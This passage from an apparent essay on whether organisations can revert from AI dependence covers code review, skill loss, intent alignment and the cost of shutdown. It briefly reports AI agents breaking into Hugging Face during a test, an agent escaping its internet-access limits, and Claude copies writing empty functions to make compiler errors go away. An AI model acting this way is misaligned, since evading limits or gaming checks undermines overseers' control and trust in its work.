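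The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same software flaws, though it had an interest in saying so. It then trained a new filter against the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had returned a few days earlier to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

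Anthropic's other models kept running throughout, so customers could go back to an older one, often by changing little more than the model's name in their requests. Requests that Fable 5's new filter blocks now go automatically to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 doesn't seem to have become essential even after its return. In July, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of spending on Anthropic's models, the largest share, according to billing data from the payment card company Ramp. Willison, who quotes the data, thinks Fable 5's price put customers off.

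The suspension was a mild test, because customers had had the model for only three days, too little time to move staff, cut stocks or sign contracts in reliance on it. The suspension still worried some firms. Digital Today, citing CNBC, reports renewed interest in open models, which a company can run on its own computers and keep running whatever a government tells the supplier.

### Losing one supplier, or all of them

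Changing models is slower for an organisation that has built one into its work. Earlier in 2026 the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that already relied on them, such as Defense, six months to do so. The replacement was at best partial, since federal agencies were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5 in June, and Bove notes that Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts. Anthropic fought the measures in court, so legal uncertainty may explain the incomplete replacement as much as technical difficulty does.

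There is little good evidence on what people do when an AI service breaks down, because most outages last hours and users can wait. On the morning of 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all had trouble. TechCrunch guessed that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, and the arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose one supplier handles 60% of all requests, and its rivals handle the other 40% and could take on a quarter more than that. If the large supplier fails, the rivals can absorb only 10 of the missing 60 percentage points, so five out of six displaced requests get no answer. A customer's plan to switch suppliers may work as long as too many other customers don't switch at the same time.

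AI laboratories have also paused their own systems. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI suspended other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access. People could not take over the paused work, since nobody can train a neural network by hand. But a training run can wait, and the main drawbacks of a pause are the delay and the ground lost to competitors.

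### Who reads the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude, and considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines were also generated automatically. However, the figure is the company's own measure of its own product. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier, higher claim by Anthropic's chief executive.

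The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. But reviewers have to read every line, however little it achieves, so the amount of code is a reasonable measure of their workload. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours to review all of it at the same pace. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged.

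*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from outside the laboratories. The study covered 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had called in June 2025 for output, measured in pull requests, to double within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues can examine before it goes in. Active developers made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

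AI may not have caused all of that rise. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was about 1.46 times. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company had many new projects and no limit on AI spending, so the researchers treat their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

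| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that the number of changes no person had reviewed rose roughly ninefold. People approved about half of all changes without comment, and that share stayed nearly constant. Reversed changes and follow-up fixes did not become more common, though He and colleagues note that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

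The company could probably have reviewed more if it had wanted to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If every pull request had been the median size, a developer's monthly output would have risen from about 740 lines to 2,700. At 300 lines an hour, an assumed speed for careful reading, reviewing that output would take nine hours a month instead of two and a half. The true review time is higher because a few changes are far larger than the median, but the company could have covered much of it by hiring or reassigning reviewers.

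Open-source projects show a similar but less even pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for those with a trace of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The exception was "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, whose review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source work, found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without explicit review. Contributors who had written little of a project's existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster than core members did.

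If the company that He and colleagues studied lost its AI tools and its developers went back to their old pace, it would produce between a third and a half fewer pull requests. That would be painful but survivable, because the company could release features late and customers could keep using the version they have. Staff are not yet a problem, since 246 of the developers were active throughout the study, which began before most of them used AI. Handwritten code would still run on customers' computers, and no law forbids it. The problem is that these developers would have to take charge of code that none of them had read, without the AI reviewer that had checked most of it.

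### A million lines in 11 days

Bun runs and packages code written in JavaScript, the main language of websites, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose rules prevent many common memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, using a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of the job, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

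The change added 1,009,272 lines. The table shows what it would take for people to read them all, depending on how fast they read.

| Reading speed | Hours of reading | People needed to finish in 11 eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 5,046 | 58 |
| 300 lines an hour | 3,364 | 39 |
| 1,000 lines an hour (skimming) | 1,009 | 12 |

At 300 lines an hour, one person would need nearly two working years to read the code, compared with Sumner's estimate of three to write it by hand. A team that read everything carefully would have saved only about a third of the labour. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so 260 people would have had to read at the same time to keep up.

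Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but he mostly supervised the process. Two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work, with instructions to find faults. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. When copies of Claude began writing empty functions to make compiler errors go away, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Before merging, he made sure the whole test suite, with more than a million checks, passed on every type of computer Bun supports.

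Translation is unusually easy to check this way, because the old program defines what the new one should do. Even so, the tests missed 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. One was a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. A comment beside the value described it as a placeholder, so anyone who read that line would probably have caught the mistake.

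Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. Fable 5 was unavailable at the time, but the code it had helped to write kept working. Withdrawing a model doesn't remove the code it has produced, which somebody still has to maintain. Bun's team seems able to do so, because the new code follows the old so closely that, in Sumner's view, anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. The team can also go back to the last Zig release, although it would lose the 128 bug fixes made since. Both will become harder as the team reshapes the code to suit Rust and adds features that never existed in Zig.

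### Working without AI after getting used to it

A fallback to human work also depends on whether people can still do it well. Several studies have measured how people perform after AI assistance is withdrawn.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, its users did 17% worse than students who had practised without it. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided this harm.

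Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among programmers. They asked 52 people to learn an unfamiliar software library and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group had finished the task slightly sooner, but the difference could have been chance. Shen and Tamkin studied people learning new skills, so the result matters more for new recruits than for engineers who learned the trade before 2023.

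The evidence on experienced staff is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. In examinations done without the system, highly experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones.

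People's willingness to work without AI may fade before their ability does. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which made the new results hard to interpret. Their reluctance may reflect dependence on AI or just a dislike of tedious work. An employer facing a long outage could also require developers to do such tasks without AI, which METR could not.

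### How far the dependence goes

Most of the economy does not yet depend heavily on AI. About 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026, according to Census Bureau figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A withdrawal would affect the other firms only through their suppliers and customers. Many firms that use AI have added it to a process that still works without it.

Even in software, much of the extra output has not reached users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If releases fell back by the same amount, users would lose far less than the drop in coding suggests. AI also wrote a much smaller share of the code outside the laboratories, at least until recently. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft put the AI-written share of its code at about 30% in April 2025, and that a study in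 *Science* found a share of about 29% for Python functions that American programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

AI also seems to matter least in the code that companies have relied on longest. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. For a bank or an airline whose main systems are decades old, losing AI tools would probably slow new work more than it would disrupt existing services.

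People at the laboratories also still decide what to work on. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a separate copy of Claude rated the best Claude model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, Claude models did better only about 20% of the time. If Claude disappeared, Anthropic would still have people who could choose the next experiment, but they would take far longer to run it.

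A company can move from shallow to deep dependence on AI quickly. Anthropic quotes an unnamed employee who had not written any code for about five months. Its spokesperson told Fortune in January 2026 that AI was writing 70 to 90% of the company's code, up from a few per cent a year earlier. A change that large could happen between two annual checks of a company's fallbacks.

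## Whether an obedient AI keeps reversion possible

A company whose dependence on AI grows this quickly might be reassured if the AI always stopped on request. Much AI safety research aims at *intent alignment*, which means that an AI system tries to do what its principal wants. An intent-aligned AI would obey an order to stop and would probably help carry it out. But by then the company might depend on the AI too heavily to give that order.

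### The argument step by step

The argument rests on five premises.

1. A principal chooses each delegation to AI.
2. Each choice is sensible at the time, because it saves money or keeps up with a rival.
3. Staff, suppliers, customers and rivals adapt to it.
4. The AI would obey an order to stop.
5. After all that adaptation, stopping would cost the principal more than it can bear.

If all five hold, the principal has a working switch but will not use it. Intent alignment ensures only that the AI obeys, so it is not enough to preserve control.

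Suppose the harm an AI system does could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and stopping it costs C. A principal who can see the harm gives the order only if the harm exceeds C. If the order works with probability p, and a failed attempt costs nothing, the power to stop the system saves an average of

$$p\,\frac{(100-C)^2}{200}$$

| How often the order works | Cost of stopping | Average saving |
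|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 40.5 |
| Half the time | 10 | 20.3 |
| Always | 80 | 2 |
| Always | 100 | 0 |

A switch that fails half the time but costs little to use is worth ten times as much as one that always works but costs 80 to use.

Conventional software is already obedient in this sense, because it stops when somebody cuts the power. CME could switch off its matching engines at any time, but its customers could not take their orders to the trading pits it has closed.

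However, people can have some control over a system they cannot stop. The payment company cannot go back to its twelve clerks, but it can tell its software to pay pharmacies before florists. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegation alone does not disempower people, who may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They would call a loss of influence permanent only if people had no realistic way to restore it, and failing to restore it by some date would not prove there was none.

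People who can no longer run a process themselves lose control of it only if they also become unable to redirect the AI, or stop noticing when they should. An obedient system accepts any correction, but somebody has to notice that it needs one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Intent alignment might supply the evidence, but it does not give the reviewer more time to assess it.

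### What the main authors argue and what they show

Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to whole societies. They say that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work to run. AI could weaken both, and a society can drift away from what people want even while each AI follows its instructions.

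They see competition as one of the main pressures to hand over decisions, since a company that insists on strict human oversight may become too slow to survive. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a job because they expect AI to take it. The number of people able to do the work manually can therefore shrink before AI takes over. If a trade has 10,000 workers with 40-year careers and stops recruiting, it loses a quarter of them in ten years without laying anyone off.

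Hendrycks and colleagues describe a cycle of "self-reinforcing dependence", in which people need more AI to keep up once AI sets the pace of a business. It begins with emails and office work and ends with supply chains that no human could manage. In the stage they call "irreversible entanglement", markets and essential infrastructure would risk collapse without AI, and people would have lost the skills to run them. They compare this to the power grid, which a country could switch off only with immense harm.

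Kulveit and colleagues discuss two earlier versions of this worry. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested that machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could cause "a slow-rolling catastrophe". This applies well to fallbacks, because a company that measures payments per hour will get more of them, while no dashboard shows whether its clerks could come back and do the work. Christiano also expected some trained systems to expand their own influence, but that is a failure of alignment, a separate problem.

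The researcher Andrew Critch developed the idea of a "production web", which he and Stuart Russell described in 2023. In this scenario, companies automate internally to work faster, then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. The web becomes self-contained when the companies no longer need people as workers or customers. A firm that wanted to leave would face faster rivals and companies unwilling to deal with it.

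These authors offer more reasoning than evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues give no data for the cycle. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the transition with a graph from a simplified model, which assumes that the share of tasks people still do falls to zero. Trading floors and grid warehouses are better evidence that a single operator can lose the ability to return to human-run processes even while its software does exactly what it is told. Nobody has shown that such losses would together leave a whole society unable to go back.

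It would also be hard to tell if they did. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. But two banks that let AI decide 90% of their loans would score the same, even if one practiced lending without AI every month and the other had dismissed its loan officers.

AI companies' own tests are unlikely to show whether customers could go back to running a process without AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists six catastrophic risks, and companies typically base their capability assessments on three of them: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control is also on the list, but a company could not find it by testing a model, because the dependence on AI lies in its customers' staffing and contracts.

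### What an obedient AI could do to help

Unlike earlier machines, an intent-aligned AI could warn people when they are losing the ability to return to human operation. When a manager at the payment company proposes renting out the clerks' old floor, the AI could point out that the bank is about to close its telephone desk too, and estimate what going back would cost after both changes. It could also keep an up-to-date paper index, explain its code in plain language, train new clerks and run drills.

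An obedient AI could also keep working while the firm rebuilt its manual operation, which is probably its most useful contribution. An AI that resisted might leave the firm with no working process in the meantime. Intent alignment therefore reduces the chance of the most dangerous kind of reversion, where everything stops at once.

People who want to withdraw the AI because they no longer trust it cannot rely on its records or training courses either. Intent alignment makes such distrust less likely, but the principal may not know that the AI is aligned.

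The principal also has to pay for the fallback. If a company has sales of $100 million and a profit of $5 million, a fallback that costs $3 million a year takes 60% of the profit, and a competitor without one can use that money to cut its prices. An AI that tries to do what its principal wants will explain the risk and then, if the principal insists, help to close the fallback. If it refused, it would be protecting the fallback by disobeying. A regulator could remove the competitive pressure by requiring every competitor to keep a fallback.

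Coordinating with counterparties is more hopeful, because AI systems acting for thousands of firms could find out which firms want to return to manual dealings and arrange a common date for the switch. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates and collective bargaining tools among possible remedies.

Better communication does much less to slow down rivals, because each gains by staying fast whatever the other would prefer. Two intent-aligned AIs advising rival firms would both recommend speed unless somebody could enforce an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that in war, a force that removed its AI would be outmatched by one that had not. Commanders could therefore have completely obedient systems and still not dare to switch them off.

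### Replacing one AI with another

A principal who is unhappy with one AI can usually switch to another, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. On this view, people lose only the ability to run the process themselves and keep the choice that matters, which is who or what does the work and for what purpose. The X-29's designers could choose its computers, even though no pilot could fly it without them.

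Whether a replacement helps depends on why the principal wants to withdraw the AI.

| Reason for withdrawal | Would another AI help? |
|---|---|
| One model has a fault | Yes |
| One supplier closes or raises its prices | Yes, if the others have spare capacity |
| A government bans one model | Yes |
| Models trained in similar ways share a fault | Only if it is built differently |
| People cannot check the work of any model | No |
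| A government bans all AI for the task | No |

Shared causes of faults make it much more likely that every supplier's model is faulty at once. Suppose there are three suppliers, and each one's model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three models are faulty is 0.1%. If half of each model's risk comes from something the models share, such as training data, that chance is about 5%, or 50 times as high.

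People also need some way to tell which system is better. Airline passengers can choose between airlines without knowing how to fly, because they can see which ones arrive late and read about the ones that crash. A shop can likewise judge an ordering system by how often its shelves are empty. It is harder to judge a system that approves loans, which may take ten years to go bad, or one that gives medical advice, since a patient might have recovered anyway. An organisation that has lost its own experts in these fields can still switch systems, but with limited evidence of which is better. Some organisations might therefore keep a few experts to judge the work, even if those experts could never do all of it themselves.

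### Refusing, cutting back and accepting

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that reinforces the loss of influence and treat the public as onlookers. Yet Luddite textile workers in England broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural protesters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters organised to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects adoption to differ between regions such as the United States, China and the European Union. If he is right, a skill lost in one region might survive in another, and people there could teach it again.

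Resistance helps most before the handover, when it can still save the clerks and their floor. Afterwards it can make people want to go back, but that doesn't reopen the bank's telephone desk. Jedlička accepts that early choices can become hard to reverse, and expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it. He concedes that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His critique gives good reason to doubt that the process is smooth or inevitable, but less reason to think that people could reverse it late.

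People can also make an impossible task easy by demanding less. They lived without today's language models in 2020, for example. The payment company needs 800 clerks to make 40,000 payments a day. But if those payments go to 10,000 suppliers, it could pay each supplier once a month, which would take ten clerks making 500 payments a day in total. To spare suppliers who have little cash, it could pay an estimate at the start of each month. If each original payment was $500, this would tie up about $200 million on average. The company would need far fewer clerks, but it would have to borrow money and still persuade the bank to deal with clerks.

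This works because small payments are easy to combine, unlike hospital patients or incoming missiles. No supplier would agree to wait a month for a reply about a lorry stuck at the gate, either. An operator can find out in advance which of its work could be reduced by combining tasks.

Some dependence may be worth accepting. Few people think depending on electricity means losing control, although no city could go back to gaslight. Governments decide which power stations to build and can close a faulty one. There are also reserves, hospital generators and plans for restoring the grid, which operators pay for and rehearse. Engineers still understand the grid during a blackout, but people who have handed diagnosis and planning to AI might need the AI to work out how to recover. The comparison supports accepting dependence on AI if somebody maintains the means of recovery, including people who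 understand the system.

Consent is also harder to establish for a whole society than for one firm. The payment company's managers can decide that losing a few days every ten years is acceptable in exchange for faster payments. When thousands of firms make the same decision separately, nobody has decided whether the country should be able to manage if all their systems were unavailable at once.

### The cost of switching off AI everywhere

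Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control from AI would be "extremely costly" from cases where it would be "impossible". When people depend on an obedient AI, the obstacle to regaining control is normally cost, because the AI does not resist. The size of that cost is much less clear, and there seems to be no good estimate for switching off AI everywhere.

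The closest work is about AI that does resist. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways a government might stop a dangerous AI that had spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, and destroying electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. Each might fail, and each risks serious collateral damage.

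These options are a poor guide to how much damage stopping an obedient AI would do, because stopping it takes no force. Much of the damage from an internet shutdown would come from losing ordinary software, including the software that handles card payments, warehouses and medical claims. A general shutdown of obedient AI would leave that software running, except where AI had become part of it.

It can be hard to know what to switch off. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise in which participants acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, AI also controlled water and power supplies, according to RAND's full report. Participants said one of the main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack. Sienicki and Sienicki add that stopping one component may not stop the process it belongs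 to. Extra copies of an AI keep a service running when one fails, and for the same reason they make a harmful process harder to stop. Even if the AI is obedient, a company may not know that its supplier's software sends requests to a model.

A general shutdown would also do more damage than the sum of separate withdrawals. Suppose a firm needs all ten of its suppliers, and each independently has a 90% chance of being able to work without AI. If one supplier loses its AI, the firm has a 90% chance of continuing to operate. If all ten lose it on the same day, the chance is 35%. Each supplier would need about a 99% chance to bring the firm's chance back to 90%.

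A halt to training new models would delay progress and hurt the companies that build them, but everyone else could go on using existing models. A halt to using AI would affect every firm that relies on it. Most industries could probably still bear that disruption, since most firms do not yet depend heavily on AI.

A government could test whether firms can still work without AI by paying a few hundred of them to do so for a while. The trial would have to include their suppliers, or the firms would rely on the suppliers' AI instead. It would also have to last long enough to use up stocks and spare time, because a shop with three days' supply would have no trouble on the first day even if it couldn't restock without AI.
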